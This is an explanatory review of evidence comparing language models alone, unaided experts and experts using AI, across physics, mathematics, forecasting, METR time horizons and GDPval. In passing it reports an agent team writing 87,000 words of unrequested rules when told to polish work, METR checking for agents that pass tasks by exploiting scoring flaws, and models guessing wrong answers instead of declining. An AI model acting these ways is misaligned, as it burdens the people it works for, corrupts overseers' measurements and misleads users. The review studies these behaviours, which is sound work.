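# Language Models and Top Human Experts: Evidence on AI Alone, Experts Alone and Experts Using AI

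## What is being compared, and with which humans

Researchers compare language models with human experts to find out how much professional and research work the models can do, and whether experts gain from using them. A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, which lets it answer questions, draft documents and write code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. An agent is a language model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a browser, files and code.

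Margondai, Rader and colleagues reviewed the published record in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) and found that between 2023 and 2026 models overtook the measured scores of human experts on a growing set of bounded, well-specified tasks, from graduate-level science questions to competition mathematics. These results do not settle whether a model can do a whole piece of professional work as well as the best people in a field, or whether those people should use it. Studies of these questions compare different things, often using the same terms.

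### Three comparisons

An unaided expert is a qualified professional who works without AI, using ordinary tools such as reference books, databases and a calculator. An augmented expert is the same kind of professional who works with an AI system and keeps the final say. AI alone means that a person writes the request, a model or agent produces the finished answer or piece of work, and no human corrects it. Some studies score answers, and others score a deliverable, which is a finished piece of work such as a memo, a spreadsheet, a design or a treatment plan. The human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same task.

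The comparisons can give very different results. Suppose a panel marks written tax opinions out of 100. Tax lawyers working without AI average 65, a model whose opinions nobody corrects averages 80, and the same lawyers average 74 when they use the model and decide what goes into the final text.

| Comparison | What it measures | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone against the unaided expert | Whether the model does the work better than the person | 80 − 65 = +15 |
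| Augmented expert against the unaided expert | Whether the expert gains from AI | 74 − 65 = +9 |
| Augmented expert against AI alone | Whether the expert improves on what the AI would have produced | 74 − 80 = −6 |

In this example, a newspaper could truthfully report that AI beats lawyers, that AI makes lawyers better, or that lawyers make AI worse. The lawyers' 9-point gain from using AI is called human augmentation. Human-AI synergy compares the pair with whichever of the two does better alone. Here that is the model, so synergy is minus 6. If the model had scored only 55, augmentation would still be 9 points, but synergy would be plus 9 because the lawyers would have done better alone than the model. A trial that measures only lawyers with and without AI would give the same result in both cases.

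A pair can do worse than one of its members because people misjudge when to trust the machine. Margondai and colleagues describe people who follow an AI when it is wrong and people who discount it when it is right. Following a wrong answer leads the pair into an error the expert might have avoided alone, while discounting right answers makes the pair do worse than the AI alone. Average synergy was negative in the pooled experiments that the review cites, which mostly tested older and simpler systems.

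### The ladder of human standards

"Expert" can mean a typical qualified worker, an experienced specialist or one of the best few practitioners in a field. Top-level performance refers only to the best few. A widely cited taxonomy by Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind and colleagues can be used to measure the large gaps between these standards. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises it, a "competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one at the 90th, a "virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "superhuman" one above every human. In a profession of 100,000 people, a system at the 90th percentile still has 10,000 people ahead of it, and one at the 99th has 1,000. The virtuoso level also covers a wide range of ability. In the version that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024)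 reproduces, it includes Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat some of the world's strongest chess and Go players.

Outperforming typical workers is weak evidence that a model can outperform the best, partly because different things limit the two groups. Typical practitioners lose marks through slips, gaps in knowledge and lack of time, and a fast model with wide reading can do better on all three. The best practitioners may stand out by seeing that the client has asked the wrong question, which a test with a fixed question cannot measure. A test can also be too easy to separate people at the top, so a model with a perfect score may be tied with thousands of people of very different ability.

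The choice of human group can change what a score means. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose subtracting the human average from a model's score and dividing by the spread of human scores (the standard deviation). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for secondary-school pupils, where people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. That puts the model 1.99 standard deviations above the average, or in about the top 3% of what the paper describes as human experts. The contestants are very able pupils, but the result does not place the model among research mathematicians.

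Other baselines use people with more expertise. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether models can predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. Its human baseline came from a group in which 74.4% held doctorates, 17.9% master's degrees and 7.7% bachelor's degrees, and each person was matched to questions in their own area. These were trained specialists, but the recruitment did not select for leaders in their fields. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, calls for developers to state each expert group's domain and its education or professional experience, because outsiders otherwise cannot tell what a comparison with "experts" means.

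One of the more demanding baselines comes from AI research. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each of eight research tasks, and only the best human attempt on each task counted. The researchers could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but a coding agent carried out the experiments for both people and models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat this baseline. The experts needed on average 2.3 times as much computing time to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best of two or three strong specialists is much harder to beat than the average one, but the sample is small and a field's best researcher may not have been in it.

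The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) has the same ambiguity. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". Other definitions require the level of most experts, so two people who agree on everything a model can do can still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### Does frontier work depend on unaided experts?

People often say that frontier work, meaning work at the edge of what a field knows, still depends on unaided human experts. That statement bundles four claims:

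- models working alone fall short of the best people;
- the work still needs a human somewhere;
- that human works better without AI;
- people must keep up their skill without AI, so that someone can check what the AI produces.

The first two claims can be true while the third is false. Suppose the best expert in a field scores 90 unaided, a model scores 80 alone, and the two together score 95. The model scores lower than the expert, and removing the expert lowers the score from 95 to 80, but the expert also scores five points lower without the model. To show that experts work better without AI, we need evidence that those experts do worse on that work when they use it, and a list of model failures doesn't provide that evidence.

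Finding out whether models alone fall short of the best humans requires direct contests, in which top people and models do the same task and judges do not know whose work they are reading. The task has to include whatever the best people are best at. TasteVal supplies the research problem, so, as its creators acknowledge, it does not test the ability to choose problems worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty and found none with a component absent from the existing literature. The human submissions contained none either, so the test gives no sign that humans are more inventive. The strongest experts were more careful about chance variation, however. They first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

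Researchers can test whether a task needs a human by comparing what a model produces on its own with what it produces under human direction. They can then vary who directs the model, because a task may need a person but not an expert. The mathematician Terence Tao observes that solving an open problem with a leading model increasingly requires no special expertise from the person who prompts it (Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*). He also points out that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after massive computation. This shows a limit of the models, but not that people do better, since people have not solved those problems either.

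Testing the claim that experts do better without AI requires a randomised trial, in which chance decides which experts may use the system. Comparing experts who choose AI with those who avoid it is not enough, because the two groups probably differ in skill and in the work they take on. The experts in the trial must also be of the standard the claim is about, because neither a gain among novices nor a loss among average practitioners shows how AI affects the best experts.

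A trial that lasts an afternoon cannot show whether experts keep their skills over years of using AI. Margondai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of judgment: deciding what to aim for, and telling whether an output is right. They see no obvious reason why using AI should erode the first, but suspect that the second fades without practice. Researchers could test the same professionals without AI before and after long use, or plant known errors in AI output and count how many of the errors they catch. The existing evidence is mixed, and the review treats the question as open. Even if skills do fade, that does not mean experts should do their daily work without AI. The review recommends scheduled practice like that of pilots, who train regularly in manual flying and still use the autopilot.

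### Who holds what

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, makes one of the strongest recent cases for AI alone. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer, and judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. The definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people and, as Mollick says, most actual jobs. "Jagged" means that the model's strengths and weaknesses follow a different pattern from a human's, so it can do expert work on one part of a task and poor work on another.

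In Mollick's examples, Fable did one task well but missed its own mistakes on another. When he told it to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and produced a plan that would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had written it by the end of a semester. When he asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, it first built a site that was accurate but joyless, then a children's game with bells to ring. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but noticed none of them itself. 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese account of Mollick's tests, describes a similar lapse. After Fable and its team of agents had made 328 virtual worlds in two days, Mollick told it to stop and polish what it had, and the agents set up a bureaucracy with 87,000 words of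 rules.

These are one experienced user's impressions, without blind judging or a human baseline. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a commentary on the post, finds the demonstration convincing, assuming Mollick is honest, but could not afford to repeat it. Mollick's definition refers to most human experts, but the business plan is measured against MBA students and the model's research paper, in the Chinese account, against a second-year doctoral student. These comparisons are good evidence that the model has passed capable trainees, but weaker evidence about experts. Mollick also does not argue that people have become superfluous. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier statement by Mollick that finding out where AI works often takes human expertise, and Mollick (2026) writes in *The Overhang* that current models can reliably do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed".

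In October 2025, after a study in which AI agents failed at most freelance projects, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, forecast positive synergy for a time. He expected people and AI together to outperform either alone, but added that "as with chess it will eventually be more efficient to use AIs alone" (Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). "More efficient" could mean that the human no longer improves the result, or that the improvement is too small to justify a salary.

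The economist and Nobel laureate Thomas Sargent argues that economics still needs human experts. In remarks reported by EconoTimes in December 2026 (*Nobel Economist Sargent Says AI Cannot Replace Human Judgment*), he said that AI advances quickly in mathematics because mathematics has agreed rules, while economists have to interpret a world in which behaviour and circumstances change. Tao gives a related explanation, that computers can check proofs and that proofs need no data from the physical world. Sargent still supports trained economists using AI for narrowly specified work, where he calls it "a very good co-author or graduate student", provided that they check it closely. He bans phones and computers from his final examinations because students who take AI shortcuts learn less.

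In *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026) worry most about how people acquire contextual judgment. In their example, a student uses AI to write a logical, well-sourced vaccination plan that would fail in practice because it overlooks unreliable refrigeration, intermittent electricity and low public trust. They argue that AI makes the judgment needed to spot such problems more valuable, but may undermine the system that has taught people to exercise it.

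Some mathematicians defend a human role without expecting to stay ahead of AI. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, reports that AI systems already produce "beautiful new ideas" and expects every mathematician to experience being unable to keep up. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, argue that people will still have to frame and rank questions even if AI becomes far stronger at research. They concede that AI may come to do this better too, but base their argument on the view that mathematics exists to expand human understanding. Comparing the performance of humans and AI could not refute that argument, and the argument gives no reason to think that mathematicians prove more without AI. Etingof and Gerovitch treat abstaining from AI as a matter of conscience and respect colleagues who choose to do so.

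Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that developers can build AI to replace workers or to strengthen teams of people and models, and that too much research now goes into replacement. If they are right, the low synergy of current systems partly reflects their developers' goals, and systems designed for joint work might score differently.

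## Tests and contests with checkable answers

The most direct way to compare a model with an expert is to give both the same questions with definite answers. Researchers fix the wording, withhold the answers and count how often each side is right. An answer may be a number that a specialist has already worked out, a program that must pass automatic checks, or the outcome of a future event. Marking takes little effort and does not depend on anyone's taste.

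Tests and contests with checkable answers compare AI alone with unaided experts. The value of the comparison depends on the answer key and on the people whose results make up the human score, and recent results give reasons to examine both.

### Fifty physics calculations

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in areas from fluid flow to quantum gravity for the hardest problems they could supply, and collected 50 in *TheoPhysEval*. Each problem had to bear on current research and have an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and absent from the literature. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that the old answer gave no clue to the new one. The team call these "turn-the-crank" problems, whose results are new and sometimes publishable but come from known techniques.

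One problem builds on a paper about black holes and their relatives in five-dimensional spacetime. The solver has to find that paper, rework its equations for four dimensions and solve them numerically, taking care near the points where they break down. One of the physicists who wrote the original paper needed about a day. The team estimate that, before modern agents, only a few other people could have solved the problem, and would have needed several days.

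The agents could search the web and write and run programs, but had no hints. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right, for an average of under $3 a problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, got 27 and 21. Without web access, Astra and Opus each solved 46. Some problems use formulas that a human would have to look up, so the team infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. The team ran each agent only once under each condition, so small differences may be due to chance.

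Astra failed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would generate a given curve. No other model solved it either. Several of Astra's other answers also appeared wrong at first, but when the team reviewed them with the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected those errors, Astra's answers were all correct.

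This matters for any test whose answer key comes from experts. If three answers in a key of 50 are wrong, a perfect solver scores 94%, and the missing 6% looks like the solver's errors. When models were much weaker than the people who wrote the keys, examiners could safely assume that any mismatch was the model's mistake, but now someone has to investigate each one. On this set, Astra made fewer errors than the original solutions contained, although the contributors were writing up exercises, not taking an exam, and some of them had used AI.

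Checking only the mismatches can raise a model's score but never lower it. This bias is probably small here, because two separate calculations seldom arrive at the same wrong decimal number unless both use the same faulty published formula.

Faulty marking may also help explain why another physics test, CritPt, gave such different results. More than 50 physicists created CritPt. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it contains 71 unpublished challenges modelled on entry-level research projects. In May 2026, Hugging Face's *physics-intern* reported that the best score was 30.6%, by GPT-5.5 Pro. Chandra and colleagues think their own problems are more advanced on average, and point to recent work suggesting that some physics benchmarks are marked inaccurately. Astra is also newer than GPT-5.5 Pro, which may explain part of the gap.

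The team conclude that some models "may have already surpassed the best human researchers" at concrete calculation. No group of physicists was tested on the 50 problems, so the models can be compared only with the contributors' solutions and some estimates of working time. Astra clearly has more breadth than any one physicist, since none could attempt more than a fraction of the set. Within a single specialty, the evidence supports the more modest claim that Astra is at least as accurate as the specialist who set the problem.

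### Mathematics and programming

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, which leaves almost no room for a stronger model to score higher.

People often compare models' FrontierMath scores with a human score of 35%. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that has compiled human baselines, traces this figure to a competition between teams drawn from 40 outstanding mathematics undergraduates and subject specialists, who had four and a half hours and internet access. The 35% is the share of problems that the teams solved between them. Subtracting it from Astra's 98% would be a mistake, because the competition did not use Tier 4 problems and four and a half hours is very little time for mathematics of this kind.

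Established contests provide better human scores because their entrants have come through national or regional selection, have often trained for years and want to win. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, secondary-school pupils write proofs for six problems over two days. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, 2026) reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced AI scores of 100% on that year's problems. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (NDTV, 2026). The systems therefore tied with the best seven pupils, and the contest cannot measure ability above that level.

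At the 2025 final of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for universities, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (The Decoder, 2025). AI alone beat the best unaided humans who entered, a result few other tests can show. However, those humans were students working in teams of three, and contest problems are designed so that a good team can finish several in five hours. Professional programmers rarely face such tight time limits.

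### Forecasting

In forecasting, nobody knows the answer when the question is asked, so a model cannot have memorised it and no expert has to write an answer key that may contain errors. Forecasters give a probability for an event, and organisers score them once the outcome is known, usually with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who always answers 50% averages 0.25.

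Forecasting tests have an unusually strong human baseline because organisers can choose people by their forecasting record. "Superforecasters" are people who finished near the top of earlier forecasting tournaments, whatever their credentials. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its continuing test for models. Superforecasters scored 0.081, adjusted for question difficulty, and the best model then tested, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). The institute's straight-line projection was that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a margin of error extending more than a year later. GPT-4.5 is several generations old, so its worse score is weak evidence about how current models would do.

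### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses people in a different way. It measures how long a task takes a skilled human, and then finds the length of task at which a model starts to fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check.
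2. It hires professionals to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so two people who take one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where reliable times are missing, METR relies on estimates or on times from quality checks.
3. The agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
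4. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length.

The curve is logistic, meaning that it falls in an S-shape from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. For a task of length t, the chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂h − log₂t)))

where b sets how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. Take a model with a horizon of 16 hours and b equal to 0.6. Its chance of success reaches 80% only on tasks about five times shorter, at roughly 3.2 hours. A user who needs reliable work will therefore find a headline horizon much too generous.

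*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a new set of harder tasks and estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. The new tasks were needed because METR had warned in May 2026 that its existing set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

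The 27-hour figure measures the difficulty of the task, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person. The figure also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest only some of the time.

The people whose times define the scale are skilled, but METR did not select them as leaders in their fields. They average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are also new to each task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and says that someone who already knew the project would be faster. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that METR let people use language models on part of the task set, the machine-learning research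 tasks known as RE-Bench. That help would have shortened the human times and so lowered the models' horizons.

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take these professionals 27 hours, and the human times come only from people who succeeded, so the horizon doesn't show that the model does as well as the professionals on those tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that METR recorded how often its human testers succeeded but has usually reported horizons at fixed success rates instead of comparing models with that human rate. If most professionals also fail a 27-hour task, a model that succeeds half the time does better than they do.

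In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with the failed human attempts included, which raised the horizons by 28–47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable, since a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026), by contrast, estimated in a March 2026 note that correcting for uncertain human times might reduce the 50% horizons of the leading models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

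Sparse data make this worse. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range that mattered most in 2025. When METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January 2026, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4.

Even if AI time horizons double at a steady rate, progress may not be steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the time a task takes a person. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about two minutes and those that take 30. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's figures are good evidence that models are improving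 rapidly, but much rougher evidence of how models compare with people today.

### Who sat the test

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has tried to put models and humans on one scale. It uses the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which assigns each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number so that together they best reproduce the known scores. The Lab treated groups of people as extra models. The table shows each group's place on the scale and some of the people whose scores were used.

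| Group | Position | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Online crowd workers |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Doctoral-level scientists outside their own field; one computer science doctoral student |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Doctoral-level scientists in their own field |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | The FrontierMath teams; the rate at which finance experts agreed with one another |
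| Top performer | 4.53 | A leading player of a location-guessing game; a three-time Olympiad gold medallist |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.54, the same as the domain experts. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81. The Lab projected that models would match the top performers by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

That projection rests on very little evidence, because its top-performer level comes from the scores of two people, one of whom was tested on guessing where photographs had been taken. Neither score shows how well the best few practitioners of a profession perform. In any case, AI systems have already matched or beaten the best human entrants in the 2025 programming final and the 2026 Olympiad, which used the kind of closed problem that the scale is meant to cover.

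The lower levels have problems too. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one group of doctoral-level experts scored 81.2% and another, which OpenAI recruited, scored 69.7%. A model that scored 75% would have beaten the experts or lost to them, depending on which group a company quoted. Scientists from other fields scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because the test's creators built the set from questions that most of these scientists had got wrong. The expert figure of 89.8% for MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, is an estimate by the test's creators.

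When the Lab included every benchmark, average humans ranked above the experts because the two groups had taken different tests. The average humans had mostly taken common-sense puzzles, which are easy for people but were long difficult for AI, while the experts had taken hard science tests. The Lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks from its main analysis to restore the expected order. It acknowledges that most groups have only two to four scores each, from studies with different time limits, tools and incentives.

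Incentives matter because a contractor paid a fixed fee for a dull task may stop at a good-enough answer, while a contestant at a world final will not. A low human score can reflect boredom or a short deadline as easily as a lack of ability, and any of these makes the model look better by comparison. A fair test would give both sides the same tools, pay people for correct answers and allow them the time they would take at work. It would also have to recruit people by their record in the task, as forecasting tournaments do.

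### Knowing when not to answer

Experts are also useful because they can tell when a question is beyond them. Most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and a blank, so guessing can't lower a model's score.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing separately in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share where the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A month earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

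Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, a model with a guessing rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16, while a model with a rate of 4% gives about two wrong answers and declines 38. A test that counts only correct answers scores them equally, but a professional who relied on the first would have to check every answer to find the 24 wrong ones. The guessing rates show large differences between models, but without a human baseline they don't show whether specialists guess less.

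A model can also err by being too cautious. When Chandra and colleagues cut off GPT-6 Astra's web access, it wrongly labeled two solvable physics problems as impossible.

### Work that comes before the question

The evidence for top-level performance is strong where someone has already posed the problem well. Chandra and colleagues stress that this happens late in research. Physicists first construct a theory, then decide which questions about it are worth asking, and only then turn a question into a calculation with a checkable answer. A good researcher who gets stuck also looks for a simpler problem that is still interesting. In the team's experience, current agents do this poorly, and when asked to propose problems they dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. The team acknowledge that they cannot quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

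METR has begun to test some of this judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding comes from a training method that rewards a model for answers a computer can verify. Developers find this method harder to apply where success is hard to define or slow to appear.

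Ordinary work also involves context that tests leave out, such as earlier conversations, a project's history and what a colleague really wants. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running automatic checks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own staff's tasks. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the extrapolation uses benchmark scores, while each company chose its own tasks and graded them in its own way, but it is hard to explain such large gaps by measurement differences alone. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,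 found that the two models at the top of Epoch's capability index did not meet the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Models are also improving at these less tidy tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

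## AI deliverables judged blind against a professional's own

Most professional work has no single correct answer. Two good lawyers will draft different contracts for the same client, and both may be sound. In a blind comparison, researchers give a model and a professional the same job, then ask someone else in the occupation which product is better without revealing who made which. This design compares AI alone with the unaided expert, and it covers qualities that no program can mark reliably, such as whether a report is clear or a drawing is usable.

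OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which was created by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, compare AI's finished work with a professional's in roughly this way. In 2026, GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval and on 6.3% of projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within these sectors, the researchers chose 44 occupations that consist mainly of computer work and account for the most pay. They include lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers, film editors and concierges. People in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

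Professionals from each occupation wrote the tasks, based on work they had done. They needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average, and the team accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own deliverable. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one task, in which the sound technician of a touring band has to draw a one-page plan showing where five musicians, their amplifiers, microphones and monitor speakers will go, with numbered lists of every input and output. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five for each.

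The team used the 220 public tasks. Other experts from the occupation read the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took them over an hour. Each model attempted every task three times and three judges graded each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect because an alert judge could guess which model had produced a deliverable from its style: OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Judges agreed with one another 71% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so a single verdict is weak evidence and only the averages deserve much trust.

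The main result is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which judges rate the AI's deliverable at least as good as the professional's. In September 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, 47.6%. An updated version of *GDPval* for the machine-learning conference ICLR (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) put the top model at roughly 74%. Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), identifies that model as GPT-5.2 Pro and splits its score into 60% wins and 14% ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

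Expert judges produced the 74% figure. They also produced the 84.9% figure if OpenAI followed the benchmark's standard method, but the company has also built an automated grader, which agrees with human experts 66% of the time. The results tables in OpenAI's next two major announcements, *GPT‑5.6* (2026) in July and the GPT-6 Astra launch announcement in September, don't include a win-or-tie rate against professionals.

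Counting ties as successes slightly inflates the model's score. Two equally good professionals who tied 14% of the time would each win 43% of comparisons and have a win-or-tie rate of 57%, so parity on this measure is somewhat above 50%. GPT-5.2 Pro was clearly above parity, winning 60% of comparisons and losing 26%.

Appearance may also have influenced the judges. In the first round, Opus 4.1 did best on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did best on following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports win rates for Opus 4.1 of 48% on PowerPoint presentations, 46% on PDFs and 14% on plain text. Good formatting may have hidden weaker content from the judges, but plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations, so the format may not be the cause.

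GDPval requests explain where to find the data and how the result should look, whereas a real client or manager often leaves the professional to work out what the job is. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Brand and Burnham found a different flaw in about 5% of the public tasks, which assume a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A newer model with web access can look up what happened, while the professional had to anticipate it. This can explain only a few points of the rise in models' scores since 2025.

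### A ranking judged by models

Expert judges are slow and expensive, so the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the 220 public tasks with language models as the judges. In its version, GDPval-AA, each model works as an agent with a command line and a web browser. The judges see two anonymous deliverables for the same task and choose the better one. Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If one model has a rating d points above another, its expected share of wins is

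1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so one rating has to be fixed as a reference point, and Artificial Analysis has changed which one it uses. Its first version used no human work, as Brand and Burnham note. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the June 2026 version placed the professionals' deliverables at about 1,000 and replaced the single judge with a panel of three models. The current version, 2.1, instead sets the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

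Claude Opus 5.5 leads the current ranking with 1,866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the three are effectively level. The ranking helps a buyer choose between models, but it doesn't measure how their work compares with a professional's, because the scale isn't anchored to any human work.

The June version did allow such a comparison, but its results look too favorable to AI. GPT-5.5 entered at 1,531, which is 531 points above the professionals and implies it would win 95.5% of contests against them. OpenAI reported 84.9% for the same model on the same tasks, even with ties included. The model ran in different software, so some of the gap may be real, but the judges may also have rated AI work more favorably than human experts do.

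### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) began with work that people had already been paid to do. The team hired 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past projects for an average of $41 each. These freelancers had averaged 2,341 hours and 89 jobs on the platform. The team also added some projects from outside Upwork's categories. They repeatedly checked the 550 initial projects for missing material and unsuitable formats, and kept 240.

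Each project has a brief, the input files and the deliverable that the professional produced. The projects fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and include architecture, product design, animation, audio, game development and data analysis. Professionals took 28.9 hours on average, though half the projects took 11.5 hours or less. The average price was $633. In one of the public examples that Brand and Burnham describe, the client wanted a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features, and the project took 60 hours. Another client wanted the song "Singin' in the Rain" arranged for a particular set of instruments, which took 30 hours.

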